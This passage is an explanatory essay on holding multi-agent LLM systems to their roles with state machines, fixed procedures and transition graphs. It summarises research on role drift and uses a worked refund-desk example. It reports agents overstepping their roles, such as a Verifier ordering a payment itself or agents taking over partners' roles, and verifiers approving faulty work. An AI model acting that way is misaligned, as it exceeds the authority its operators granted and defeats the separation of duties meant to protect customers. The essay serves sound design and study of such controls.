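# Holding language-model agents to their roles with state machines, fixed procedures and graphs instead of prompts

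## How agents are given roles, and how they leave them

A language model is a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation of it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check agent behaviour, defines a language-model agent as a system in which the model selects and orders actions from a predefined set of tools to reach a goal. In practice, the agent runs in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model a text, and the model returns either a message or a request to use a tool, for example to search a database or make a payment. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the extended text back to the model. A multi-agent system runs several of these loops and passes messages between them, usually with a different job for each agent.

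Designers can put that division of labour in the prompt that each model reads or in the code that runs the models. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of agent teamwork, notes that prompts typically specify the roles and no access controls enforce them. Several systems move part of the division of labour into code. StateFlow uses a state machine, a program that is always in one of a finite set of states and moves between them only by listed transitions. MetaGPT uses a standard operating procedure, a written sequence of steps, each with a responsible agent and a required handover. LangGraph uses a graph whose edges are the permitted next steps.

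### The role prompt and the growing context

A role prompt describes an agent's job and the work it must leave to others. It is normally part of the system prompt, the text at the start of the model's input.

Suppose a refund desk has three agents, each with a role prompt. The Retriever is supposed to find the customer's order and post the record. The Verifier is supposed to compare the record with the refund policy, answer "approve" or "refuse" with a reason, and leave searching and paying to the others. The Executor is supposed to pay approved refunds and do nothing else. The desk is prompt-only, meaning that its roles and procedure exist only as text the models read. All three agents share one conversation and one set of tools, including the payment tool.

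A model of this kind has no memory between calls beyond the text it receives, so the program has to resend the conversation each time. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write out the input for the two-agent case as the system prompt, then every message from both sides in order, then the latest message awaiting a reply. The system prompt stays the same length while the messages accumulate. If the Verifier's role prompt is 200 words long and an average message is 150, the role prompt makes up 57% of the input when the first message arrives and about 4% after thirty. About twenty of those thirty messages will come from the Retriever and the Executor, and will be about searching and paying.

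### Role drift

Role drift happens when an agent shifts from its assigned function to another agent's during a conversation or a course of training. Suppose a customer at the refund desk wants her money back for a kettle that arrived broken. The Retriever posts the order, one kettle at £40, and the Verifier approves the refund. The customer then mentions a second parcel. Around the fifteenth message, the Verifier adds to its verdict that the Retriever should pull the courier's records next and that both refunds should go out as one payment. This is planning, and it takes over choices that belong to the other two agents. Because the suggestion is sensible, no one objects, and it stays in the context for every later turn. Ten messages later, the Verifier approves the second refund and, in the same turn, uses the payment tool to order the payment itself.

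Both refunds may well be correct, but approving money is no longer separate from moving it, and that separation was the reason for having a Verifier. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, define role drift similarly, as a breach of what a role authorises an agent to do. They stress that the offending message can be locally reasonable, and that other agents may take it as valid once it enters the shared conversation.

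A Verifier that approves a refund it should refuse is doing its own job badly. This is a different problem from drift, and a common one. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that an automatic grader rejected.

*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines role overstepping as behaviour that falls within the responsibilities in another role's instructions, such as a code reviewer editing the code. Persona drift is a broader term for any departure from an assigned or trained character, whether or not the agent takes over somebody else's work. Much of the evidence concerns persona drift and applies only partly to the refund desk.

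### The evidence that prompted roles weaken

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) provides early counts of role flips in CAMEL, a collection of simulated conversations in which one model gives instructions in one occupation and another carries them out in a second. In one conversation, an accountant is supposed to direct an actor through some bookkeeping, but by the ninth message the accountant is promising to enter the expenses itself, and the actor replies by asking for the next request. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole collection, and flips were rare in the first six messages. Those averages are limited evidence that the risk rises as a conversation goes on, since a longer conversation has more chances to contain a flip even if the risk per message never changes. Flip rates also differed as much as tenfold between occupations,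 and conversation length did not explain the difference.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length more directly. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as an instruction always to answer in French. For each round, they replaced the partner's message with a probe question and used a small program to score the reply. Over eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's.

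Both results come from models that are now outdated. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) moved to business settings, where a customer agent bargained with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Depending on the model, one agent took on its partner's role, or "echoed" it, in 5% to 70% of conversations, on average at turn 7.6. Stronger role prompts did not eliminate the problem. Gemini-2.5-Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73%, even when its prompt said explicitly that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Models that reason at length before answering echoed only slightly less often than those that do not (32.8% against 37.7%). About 93% of all runs ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those runs, so the success rate would not have revealed it.

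Yang and colleagues studied teams more like the refund desk. When they ran ChatDev, a simulated software company, on a 14-billion-parameter model, agents overstepped their roles in 35.8% of tasks. The figure rose to 55.9% with a much smaller model. Both are small open models, much less capable than the current best.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested persona drift in four models, including the recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Without intervention, the student's score on a symptom scale from 0 to 54 fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Repeating the full persona text at intervals slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%. Instructions that named the specific behaviours that had faded slowed it by 87%, but none of these interventions stopped it completely.

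The size of the effect varies widely, though. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took snapshots of a long real coding session and asked 23 models unrelated questions from inside it, such as which programming language they liked best. Compared with meaningless filler of the same length, the session moved 17 of them away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly moved. Across the paper's larger set of 57 sessions, the sign of the average depended on which model did the judging. Drift also depends on the kind of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked models' internal activity, reports only slight drift in coding and writing and much more in talk about emotional troubles or AI self-awareness. A refund desk looks more like coding and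 writing, so it would be a mistake to use the ADHD figures to predict drift there.

### Proposed causes

It is not yet known why this happens. The oldest proposal concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs every earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. Li and colleagues added up the weights on the system prompt at step *t* and called the sum π(*t*). If a model spread its attention evenly, π(*t*) would be the prompt's length divided by the length of all the text so far, and would shrink smoothly with each word. In LLaMA2-7B, it instead stayed roughly level within a turn and dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues showed only that this decay occurs together with drift, and they offer it as a hypothesis about drift. In support of the hypothesis, a method that boosts attention to the prompt balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives.

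Newer results fit the attention account less well. Ding and colleagues found the shift already present at the first tenth of a session and slightly smaller later on, although dilution should make it grow. In another case, a personal agent named Paul suddenly denied being Paul. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced the denial to a software fault that sent the persona text on the first turn only. In tests with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, the persona failed in 37 of 40 sessions under that fault and in none of 46 when the program re-sent the text every turn. Raising the number of automated check-ins from one to fifteen did not make failure more likely. Because the prompt was missing rather than diluted, this does not refute the attention account, but it does show that a role prompt can hold very firmly when it stays in place.

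Without its persona, the agent called itself Claude, the default assistant. That fits another hypothesis, from Luo and Laban's *SPASM* (2026), that training rewards models for being helpful and giving advice but gives them little practice at being the client. In their example, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asks the adviser, in its second message, whether the adviser has considered making a budget. Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise saw customer agents slip out of role more often than sellers. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that, with no human partner present, a model's character settles into whatever mode training reinforced most. If so, the Verifier is the weak point of the refund desk, because an agent that should say yes or no and then stop is very unlike a helpful assistant.

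Agents may also copy one another. Luo and Laban describe a loop in which one agent's small slip enters the other agent's context, looks like the norm there, and comes back amplified. Maliha and colleagues similarly hypothesise that agents drift towards other roles rather than in random directions. In their pilot data, distance from an agent's own role and closeness to other roles correlated at 0.76. This is not a fair test of the hypothesis because the two measures aren't independent. Behaviour that falls outside one role is more likely to fall within another, so the method itself produces some of the correlation.

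The best causal evidence supports a more mundane explanation, that agents confuse who said what. Chat models learn from transcripts with "user" and "assistant" labels, and when two models talk, those labels can be wrong from one side's point of view. Luo and Laban relabelled the history as "self" and "partner" for each agent without changing the words. Between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, the share of conversations in which human annotators saw an agent adopt its partner's role fell from 82% to zero. It also fell to zero in the eight other pairings. These tests covered only two-party conversations on a few models, and relabelling reduced persona drift without ending it.

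### Three things code can hold in place

A designer can limit the damage without knowing why an agent leaves its role. Code can control when an agent acts, what it can access, and what output it can send. At the refund desk, these controls stop different faults.

Sequence control is code that decides which agent acts next. The program calls the Retriever, waits for the record, calls the Verifier, and calls the Executor only after an approval, so the Executor cannot pay early. State machines, standard operating procedures and graphs are all mainly forms of sequence control. But controlling the order of turns does not restrict what an agent does during its turn. If the agents share a set of tools, the Verifier can wait for its turn and then make the payment itself.

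Access control, code that decides what an agent can see and which tools it can call, closes that gap. If only the Executor has the payment tool, the Verifier's attempt to pay fails however far it has drifted from its role. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of barrier in software teams by running each role in its own container, with permissions that the operating system enforced. The Verifier tried to edit the Executor's code 72 times, compared with 256 in prompt-only teams, but the Executor did the planning 416 times, compared with 261. A plausible reason is that the Executor could no longer see the full requirements and had to work out more for itself, though the experiment does not isolate this. A permission system can't stop an agent from planning, because an agent can plan in text without any special tool.

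So the Verifier can still write, during its own turn and without using a forbidden tool, that the Executor should pay both refunds at once, and the Executor may obey. Preventing this requires an admission check, which is code that decides whether a finished message or action goes through. The simplest version lets the Verifier send only "approve" or "refuse", an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Free text is harder to check. Maliha and colleagues' system scores each message for signs of other roles' functions, has a model rewrite any offending message, and scores the new version before the other agents see it. This kind of check depends on accurate scoring.

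Admission checks can cover actions too. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose comparing each critical action with the rules in force, the agent's delegated authority and the supporting evidence, and blocking it if any comparison fails. Suppose the Verifier has approved £40 and the Executor tries to pay £80. The Executor is acting in its turn and using its own tool, so only a check of the payment against the approval catches the error. This check happens after the model has read its input, so access control is still needed to keep the Verifier from seeing information it shouldn't, such as the customer's card number.

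## The case for a state machine

A program that decides which agent acts next has to keep track of how far the work has got and which steps are allowed next. Engineers have long written such programs as state machines, to run traffic lights or control enemies in video games. In *StateFlow*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed running language models the same way. They wanted to solve more tasks at lower cost rather than keep agents in role, but their argument is relevant to both.

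### Separating the process from the work

At the time, most agents relied on one long prompt to guide them through a procedure. ReAct, a widely used method of this kind, shows the model a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions. At every step, the program sends the model the same examples and everything that has happened so far. The model therefore has to work out how far the task has progressed as well as do the next part.

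Wu and colleagues call these two jobs "process grounding" and "sub-task solving". They think it is unrealistic to expect a model always to judge its own progress correctly, and almost impossible for anyone else to track those judgements reliably. So they leave the model only the sub-tasks, while a program keeps track of the process and gives the model a short instruction for the current step.

In one example from the StateFlow paper, a model has to query a database for the names and grades of all high schoolers. With ReAct, the model guesses that there is a table called "high_schoolers" and gets an error. It then lists the tables, finds one called "highschooler", looks at its columns and writes a query that works. Someone who knew databases would have listed the tables first. A prompt can recommend that order, but the model may not follow it. In StateFlow, the program lists the tables before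 the model writes anything.

The same split would help the refund desk. The program would call the Verifier only when there was a record to verify, so the Verifier would never have to work out whose turn it was. It also wouldn't see the instructions for finding orders or paying customers.

### The definition and the algorithm

A textbook finite-state machine has a finite set of states *S*, one of which is the starting state, and a finite alphabet of input symbols Σ. It reads the symbols one at a time, and a transition function *δ*: *S* × Σ → *S* gives the next state from the current state and symbol. The simplest machines only accept or reject their input. A transducer also produces output as it reads, and Wu and colleagues start from this type because an agent has to act between one state and the next.

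An agent has no fixed string of symbols to read, so StateFlow uses the record of the conversation instead. Its definition has six parts, ⟨*S*, *s*₀, *F*, *δ*, Γ, Ω⟩:

- *S* is the set of states. For the database task, these are Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End.
- *s*₀ is the initial state, here Init.
- *F* is the set of final states, at which the process stops. Here it contains only End.
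- Γ is the set of all possible messages, which may be fixed prompts, model responses or feedback from tools. Γ* stands for the history, the list of messages so far.
- Ω is the set of output functions. Each one takes the history and returns a new message, by calling a model with a particular instruction, calling a tool or supplying a fixed text.
- *δ*: *S* × Γ* → *S* is the transition function, which takes the current state and the history and returns the next state.

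StateFlow's transition function is more powerful than a textbook state machine's because it can depend on the whole history, which has no fixed limit. A textbook machine's next state depends only on its current state and one input symbol, so a finite table describes everything the machine can do. A designer who wants to check a StateFlow machine by reading its table has to keep the transition conditions simple. In the database task, the conditions depend on the latest command and its result.

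The algorithm is short:

1. Start the history with the task.
2. Set a counter to zero.
3. Set the current state to *s*₀.
4. As long as the current state is not a final state, repeat steps 5 to 7.
5. Run the state's output functions in order, adding each result to the history before running the next.
6. Apply *δ* to the current state and the history to get the new state.
7. If the counter has reached the maximum number of transitions, stop and return the state and the history.
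8. Once the current state is a final state, return it with the history.

The counter is supposed to prevent endless loops, but the published pseudocode never increases it, so a working program needs one more line.

In step 6, the program takes over the process, and Wu and colleagues describe two ways of writing it. One is string matching, where code searches a message for a fixed piece of text. In the database task, an error message leads to the Error state, where the model is instructed to read the message and repair the query or inspect another table. A successful command to describe a table leads to Solve, and a successful query leads to Verify. In Verify, the model checks whether the result answers the question, and if it writes "submit", the process ends.

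The other way is to ask a model, for example, whether the history shows that the problem is solved. Wu and colleagues recommend this when the messages vary too much for string matching. It copes better with unexpected wording, but it also brings back the kind of judgement they wanted to take away from the model. This does less harm than in a prompt-only system, because the model answers one narrow question and can only choose among the listed next states. Even string matching may depend indirectly on a model's judgement, since the code that looks for "submit" is completely reliable but the model decides when to write it.

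### The refund desk as a transition table

The refund desk needs five states. The process starts in Find and ends in either Closed or Staff, where a human employee takes over.

| Current state | What the program runs | Result | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The Retriever searches for the order | The tool returns a record | Check |
| Find | The Retriever searches for the order | The tool returns no record | Staff |
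| Check | The Verifier compares the record with the policy | The first word is "approve" | Pay |
| Check | The Verifier compares the record with the policy | The first word is "refuse" | Closed |
| Check | The Verifier compares the record with the policy | Anything else | Check |
| Pay | The Executor makes the payment | The tool reports success | Closed |
| Pay | The Executor makes the payment | The tool reports an error | Staff |

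A limit of ten transitions stops a Verifier that keeps giving unusable answers.

Only one row leads to Pay, so the program never calls the Executor unless the Verifier has just sent a message that begins with "approve". Pay leads only to final states, so the program calls the Executor at most once per run. Every run ends after at most ten transitions. Anyone can confirm these three facts by reading the table. They hold for any model, however far it has drifted, because they depend only on the code.

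Like any control on the order of steps, the table does not restrict what an agent does during its turn. The Verifier could still use a shared payment tool while the machine is in Check, or approve a refund it should refuse.

The machine also doesn't filter what the Verifier writes after "approve". StateFlow hides each agent's instructions from the others, but an output function receives the whole history, including other agents' messages, so the Executor would read any advice that the Verifier added.

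The one row that leads to Pay still needs an accurate condition. If the code looked for "approve" anywhere in the message, it would also accept "I cannot approve this".

### What the experiments measured

StateFlow's experiments are dated, since they used the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. The main test, InterCode SQL, has 1,034 questions, each with a working database. The agent could interact with the database up to ten times, and Wu and colleagues counted a success only if the final output fully matched the reference.

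Wu and colleagues compared StateFlow with ReAct and with Plan & Solve, which asks the model to write a plan and then carry it out. ReAct's original worked examples begin with a guessed query that fails, so StateFlow might beat ReAct merely because it follows a better procedure. The researchers therefore added a second version of ReAct, with the examples rewritten to begin by listing the tables, as StateFlow does.

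| Method | GPT-3.5: tasks solved | GPT-3.5: total cost | GPT-4: tasks solved | GPT-4: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan & Solve | 47.68% | $2.38 | 56.19% | $44.70 |
| ReAct | 50.68% | $17.70 | 60.16% | $147 |
| ReAct, rewritten | 57.74% | $18.10 | 57.93% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.73% | $3.82 | 69.34% | $36 |

Comparing StateFlow with the rewritten ReAct prompt is a fair test of whether a procedure works better in code than in a prompt, because both systems follow roughly the same procedure. With GPT-3.5, rewriting the prompt closed just over half the gap between ReAct and StateFlow, leaving StateFlow 6.0 points ahead. With GPT-4, rewriting the prompt slightly lowered ReAct's success rate, and StateFlow was 11.4 points ahead of the rewritten version.

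Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in wording between StateFlow's instructions and the ReAct examples, rather than from code. For example, StateFlow's instructions include an explicit reminder to return only the fields the question asks for, and an extra column is enough to fail a task. Wu and colleagues did not try the same wording in a single prompt.

The results by difficulty suggest that the state machine helped on the hardest questions. With GPT-3.5, StateFlow solved 36.7% of these and the rewritten prompt 19.9%, though the rewritten prompt did slightly better on questions of medium difficulty (66.1% against 62.9%). The hardest questions often require combining several tables, and they lead to more failed commands. Of the hardest questions that StateFlow solved, 20% had passed through the Error state, compared with 9% of the easy ones.

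Wu and colleagues also removed states one at a time, again with GPT-3.5. The success rate fell from 63.73% to 62.28% without Verify and to 58.80% without Error. Removing Observe, in which the model has to inspect the relevant tables before it writes a query, caused the largest loss. The success rate fell to 57.83%, and the share of failed commands rose from 6.8% to 17.0%. Solve still included an instruction to inspect tables if necessary, so an optional step worked less well than a compulsory one with its own instruction. This is the paper's best evidence that structure matters beyond good advice.

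StateFlow costs less than ReAct because it splits one long prompt into short ones. ReAct's prompt is 2,043 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the program sends it at every step. StateFlow's longest instruction is 400 tokens. The state machine makes the split easy because the current state determines which instruction to send.

A second test used ALFWorld, a text game with 134 household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. The machine has separate states for finding and picking up the object, processing it and putting it down. It leaves the Pick state only when the game reports that the agent has picked something up. If the agent picks up the wrong object, the machine moves to an error state, where the agent puts it back. With GPT-3.5, StateFlow solved 83.3% of the tasks for $2.60, while ReAct solved 55.5% for $6.60. A team of three conversing agents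 solved 67.7%. Wu and colleagues did not rewrite ReAct's prompt to match the machine in this test, so the 28-point difference reflects both the better procedure and its enforcement.

In one run, 15 of the 21 failures ended in the Pick state, where a single instruction covered searching the house, opening cupboards and taking the object. After this and two other states were split into smaller ones, the success rate rose to 88.8% at a slightly lower cost. A state machine at least lets its designer see where the work fails, which is hard to tell from a prompt-only run.

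These experiments measured solved tasks, failed commands and dollars spent, but not role drift. A single agent moving through the phases of a job also has little opportunity to take over another agent's work. The results support the claim that code keeps track of a process better than these two models did, but they don't show that a state machine would stop the Verifier from giving orders to the Executor.

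### Speaker transitions in group chats

AutoGen, an open-source framework for agent teams that continues as AG2, lets several agents share a group chat. By default, a manager model reads the conversation and picks the next speaker. The number of possible handovers grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so larger teams give the manager more opportunities to choose badly.

AG2's *FSM Group Chat* (2024) describes how a designer can narrow that choice by listing, for each agent, which agents may speak next or which may not. In the demonstration, a User, a Planner, an Engineer, an Executor and a Critic take turns adding one to a number until they reach 20. The list allows seven of the twenty possible handovers between different agents. After the Engineer, for example, only the Critic or the Executor may speak.

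AG2 puts the conditions in each agent's description instead of the list, in ordinary English for the manager model to read. For example, the Executor should speak next if the Engineer's number is a multiple of three, and the Critic should speak next otherwise. In the published run of twenty handovers, the list left only one candidate five times. The manager model had to choose the other fifteen times, and it chose correctly each time. But this was one run of a counting game, which is weak evidence about long conversations.

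At the refund desk, such a list could allow the Executor to speak only after the Verifier, but it could not require the Verifier to have approved the refund. The manager model would decide whether the Verifier had approved it, and if the model misread a refusal, it could call the Executor without breaking any rule in the code.

The designer can close this gap by replacing the manager's choice with a function in code. AG2's *StateFlow*, a guide to building StateFlow as a group chat, does this for a team that finds and summarises research papers. After the Coder, the function always calls the Executor. If the Executor reports a failure, the function calls the Coder again. Otherwise, it calls the Scientist.

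The guide also shows how a condition can go wrong. Its function treats a run as failed only if the Executor's whole message is "exitcode: 1". In a sample conversation in AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows*, the Executor's message gives the exit code, followed by an explanation and the program's output. If failure messages have the same form, the exact match will never succeed, and the function will send failed work to the Scientist. The function in *Customized GroupChat flows* avoids this by checking only whether the message contains the string. Code applies even mistaken conditions exactly, so a designer has to test conditions on real messages.

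In AG2's current version, the designer of a *TransitionGraph* specifies the first speaker, the transitions, what happens when no transition applies (by default, the conversation ends) and, optionally, a maximum number of turns. These correspond closely to StateFlow's initial state, transition function and counter. A central hub now enforces the turns and, according to AG2, validates every message against the graph, whereas the older version controlled only the choice of speaker.

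### Who draws the machine?

Whoever designs a state machine has to know the job well enough to list its states, foresee its failures and write an instruction for each step, a limitation Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They designed their database machine after studying ReAct's examples and noticing a better order of work, and they gave their ALFWorld machine different paths for different types of task. A prompt also needs an author, but the model may improvise if the author forgets a case. Wu and colleagues suggest that models might eventually build the machines themselves.

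*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) uses a designer model to write the state machine from a general description of a type of task, such as developing software. The model first writes the agents, each with a name, a role prompt and a set of tools, and then the states and transitions. Each state has an instruction, an agent to carry it out and a list of "listeners", the only other agents that receive the result. The design therefore also controls part of what each agent sees.

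The first draft usually has too many states, so another model compares them in pairs and merges those whose agents have roles that are too similar. In one machine-learning example, this reduced five states to three. The finished machine handles every task of that type without a new design.

A model also decides the transitions. After each turn, a "condition verifier" checks the agent's output against conditions such as whether the code is "clean, efficient, and functional". If one holds, the machine moves to the corresponding state. That state may be an earlier one, so a tester that finds a bug can send the work back to the programmer. If none holds, the same agent gets feedback and tries again.

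Zhang and colleagues had their system write five small programs, including a game of Snake and a weather app, and checked four features of each. With GPT-4o, its programs passed 85% of the checks, while those from MetaGPT, which follows a procedure people designed in advance, passed 35%. The system also averaged 0.83 on a normalised scale across five machine-learning tasks, just below the 0.86 of the best human-designed system for such work. When Zhang and colleagues removed its ability to return to earlier states, its software score fell to 35%. With only twenty checks, these percentages are rough, but a drop from seventeen passes to seven is large. The ability to go back seems to have mattered more here than keeping to a fixed order.

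Their other results are weaker evidence for state machines, because the system's agents could also use a search engine and run code. With these tools, the system scored 0.60 on a set of difficult science questions and 0.86 on a writing task that required trivia, ahead of every prompting method in the comparison. Without them, it scored 0.52 on the science questions, below two of the prompting methods, and 0.79 on the writing task, level with the best of them.

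*MetaAgent* therefore answers only part of the objection. It removes the human designer, but the machine's quality now depends on the model that designs it. When GPT-3.5 designed the machine and GPT-4o carried it out, the system scored zero on two of the five machine-learning tasks. The condition verifier also has the same role prompt as the agent whose work it judges, with the transition conditions added. Verifiers in Kim and colleagues' tests often approved faulty work, so a transition that depends on such a verdict offers much less assurance than one that depends on a payment tool's reply.

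A more modest answer keeps the human designer but makes mistakes easy to correct. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores the machine as data, separately from the code that carries out the actions, so a designer can change the machine without reprogramming anything. Its machines are hierarchical, so a state can contain smaller states, and a transition out of the larger state applies to all of them. At the refund desk, a single transition from "Handling a refund" to Staff could cover Find, Check and Pay. A fixed rule or a model chooses among the available transitions, but if only one is available, the program takes it automatically.

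Chen and colleagues compared their machines with direct prompting on three tasks, using five models for each. The machines did better in 12 of the 15 cases, equally well in one and slightly worse in two. The clearest gain was in choosing class names for software designs, where experts have an established method that a machine can copy. On that task, a combined measure of accuracy and completeness rose by 6.6 points on average. The average gain across the five models was only 2.4 points in writing code and 1.1 in answering questions about a scene.

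Redesigning a state machine could also save money. In code generation, a version that reused its tests after a failure made about half as many model calls as one that wrote new tests each time, with similar results.

The state machines helped the smaller models in every case, but they helped the larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, in only three cases out of six. A capable model may need less help keeping track of these tasks. Chen and colleagues offer another possible reason. They developed the machines on smaller models and may have fitted them to those models' weaknesses. However, StateFlow's lead over the rewritten prompt was larger with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. It is therefore unclear from these papers whether stronger models need state machines less, and all the models tested are now well behind the best.

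The work closest to the question of staying in role concerns fictional characters. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn a written description of a character into code. The model lists the states that the description implies, such as moods or allegiances, and adds "unactivated" and "other". It then writes a function that takes the current state, the scene and the latest action and returns the next state. When the function needs to interpret the story, it sends a yes-or-no question to a smaller model. In a Mario example, the question is whether Mario gets a super mushroom, and a yes changes his state from "small" to "super". Main characters have about 12 to 24 such machines on average, depending on the story, each with around five states.

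Peng and colleagues first tested Wu and colleagues' premise, that models are bad at keeping track of a process. They gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it the written rules of a state machine, a starting state and a sequence of one to ten actions, and asked for the final state. Even with the complete rules, the models became less accurate as the sequences grew longer, especially when they answered without reasoning first. Step-by-step reasoning recovered much of the lost accuracy, but took about 25 times as long as running the machine as code. The code was always right because the same machines had generated the correct answers.

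The second test used 5,141 scenes from six well-known stories, including *A Game of Thrones*. A model predicted what a character would do next, and another model scored the prediction as consistent with the real plot (100), neutral (50) or contradictory (0). With GPT-4.1 and main characters, the score was 80.39 with no description in the prompt, 81.10 with the description, 81.23 when the model also wrote out the character's new state in prose after each action, and 82.65 with the state machines.

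The prose version serves the same purpose as the rewritten ReAct prompt in Wu and colleagues' experiment, because it gets the same information as the machine and differs only in how it updates the state. The advantage of code over prose was thus about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. Code also needed fewer model computations, about 30 per turn against 131. For a model with only a billion parameters, the machines scored 62.77 and the plain description 57.16, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that weaker models gain more.

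Remembering the state accounted for much of the benefit. When Peng and colleagues reset the machines to "unactivated" before every transition, the average across all characters fell from 83.67 to 82.58, close to the 82.45 of a system that turned the description into code but kept no state.

This tests consistency, so it is closer to a test of persona drift than solving database questions is. But it doesn't test drift in conversation, because each scene comes from the published story. A model that gets one scene wrong doesn't have to continue from its own mistake, whereas an agent at the refund desk does.

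The machines also have limits. The set of states is fixed, so a character cannot acquire a new skill halfway through the story. The next state depends only on the current state and the latest action, so a character cannot become reluctant to repeat something that failed earlier. The transitions can also be wrong, because a model writes them.

They also control the model less than StateFlow does. In StateFlow, the state determines which instruction the model gets, which tools the program runs and when the process may end. In Peng and colleagues' system, code works out that a character is angry and adds this to the prompt, but the model can still write a cheerful reply.

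## The case for a fixed procedure with written handovers

StateFlow controls the order of work but does not filter what agents write to one another. MetaGPT, a simulated software company of language-model agents, also controls what one agent hands to the next. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) argues that agents should exchange documents in a set format instead of chatting.

### Documents instead of conversation

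Giving agents a fixed procedure with written handovers copies the way people already work. Many professions have settled on standard operating procedures, which also set standards for the documents people hand over. In a software company, for example, a product manager writes a requirements document under familiar headings, so the programmers know where to look in it.

Hong and colleagues worry that agents allowed to talk freely may chatter idly or distort information. In their mock example of chatter, Alice, a product manager, says hello and Bob, an architect, asks whether she has had lunch. Information can be distorted as in the telephone game, where a whispered message changes with each person who passes it on. If one agent invents a detail, the next may treat it as fact and build on it. A document with required headings leaves little room for small talk, and an empty section shows that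 something is missing.

They were trying to improve software, but the argument also applies to role drift. At the refund desk, a form for the Verifier's verdict would have no field for instructions to the Executor, although the Verifier could still put them in the free-text field where it gives its reasons. The Executor would also no longer read a long conversation about other agents' work, so its own role prompt would make up a larger share of its input.

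### One request, five roles

The paper's appendix follows a request for a Python program with which the user can draw an image. Five agents handle it in a fixed order:

1. The Product Manager writes a requirements document. It restates the request and adds goals, competing products and "user stories", which are short statements of what a user wants and why.
2. The Architect turns this into a system design. It names the software libraries to use, lists the files to write, defines the main parts of the program and charts how they call one another.
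3. The Project Manager writes a task list, with each code file as a separate task.
4. The Engineer writes the code. One file in the example creates a button that opens a colour chooser.
5. The QA (quality assurance) Engineer writes unit tests, short programs that each check one part of the code. One of them checks that the initial colour is black.

The user asked for a drawing program, but the published requirements document records the original request as one for a colour meter, which displays the colour values of whatever is under the mouse. The Architect then designs a colour meter and writes under the heading for anything unclear that the requirement is clear. The appendix probably mixes documents from two runs, since the finished program lets the user draw. Still, both documents have the right form, so a check of the headings alone would have passed a design for the wrong product.

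### How documents reach the right agent

Agents publish their documents to a shared message pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs. The Architect, for example, subscribes to the requirements document but has little reason to subscribe to the test reports. An agent starts work only when everything it depends on has arrived. The subscriptions therefore determine the order of work, without a manager model to pick which agent goes next.

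Subscriptions keep irrelevant text out of an agent's input, but they don't strictly control access. Hong and colleagues describe a pool from which any agent can retrieve information directly. A customer's card number at the refund desk would need stronger protection.

Tools also differ by role. The Product Manager can search the web, and the Engineer can run code. The Engineer writes a file, runs unit tests on it and, if they fail, uses the earlier documents to look for the error. It repeats this loop until the tests pass or it has retried three times. Running the tests shows whether the code works on those cases, which another model's opinion cannot do. Hong and colleagues added the loop because their first version relied on models to review the code and had overlooked errors.

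### What the code fixes

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that MetaGPT encodes procedures "into prompt sequences", so not all of the procedure is program code. The division between prompts and code is easiest to see in *MultiAgent 101*, a tutorial in which DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, builds a small team of a coder, a tester and a reviewer.

Each role has one line of code that lists the actions it can carry out and another that lists the kinds of message that activate it. A user's request activates the coder, code activates the tester, and tests activate the reviewer. When an agent finishes, the program labels its message with the action that produced it. If the reviewer drifts from its role and writes a new version of the coder's function, the program still publishes this as a review, so it doesn't activate the tester. The reviewer therefore cannot take the coder's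 place in the procedure, whatever it writes. This protects against one consequence of role drift without depending on any model's judgement.

However, the label records only the kind of message. An Executor that waited for verdicts would start work after a refusal as well as after an approval. In a state machine, the transition to Pay can require the word "approve", but in MetaGPT the designer would have to add that test to the Executor's own code, which the framework allows. Roles that need several documents also require care, because in the tutorial's version any one message of a listed kind is enough to activate a role.

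The form of a document depends partly on code and partly on a prompt. The coder is prompted to return only a Python function, and a separate short function then extracts the code from the reply. The reviewer is prompted to write one critical comment, but its reply goes into the pool unedited. If the reviewer writes five comments and a plan for the next version, they all go into the pool.

Each agent's profile, goal and constraints are entirely prompt text. Hong and colleagues experimented with letting agents rewrite their own constraints before each project, using feedback from earlier ones. This may help agents learn, but it also gives their roles a new way to change over time. The subscriptions and document formats stayed fixed in that experiment.

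### The comparison with ChatDev

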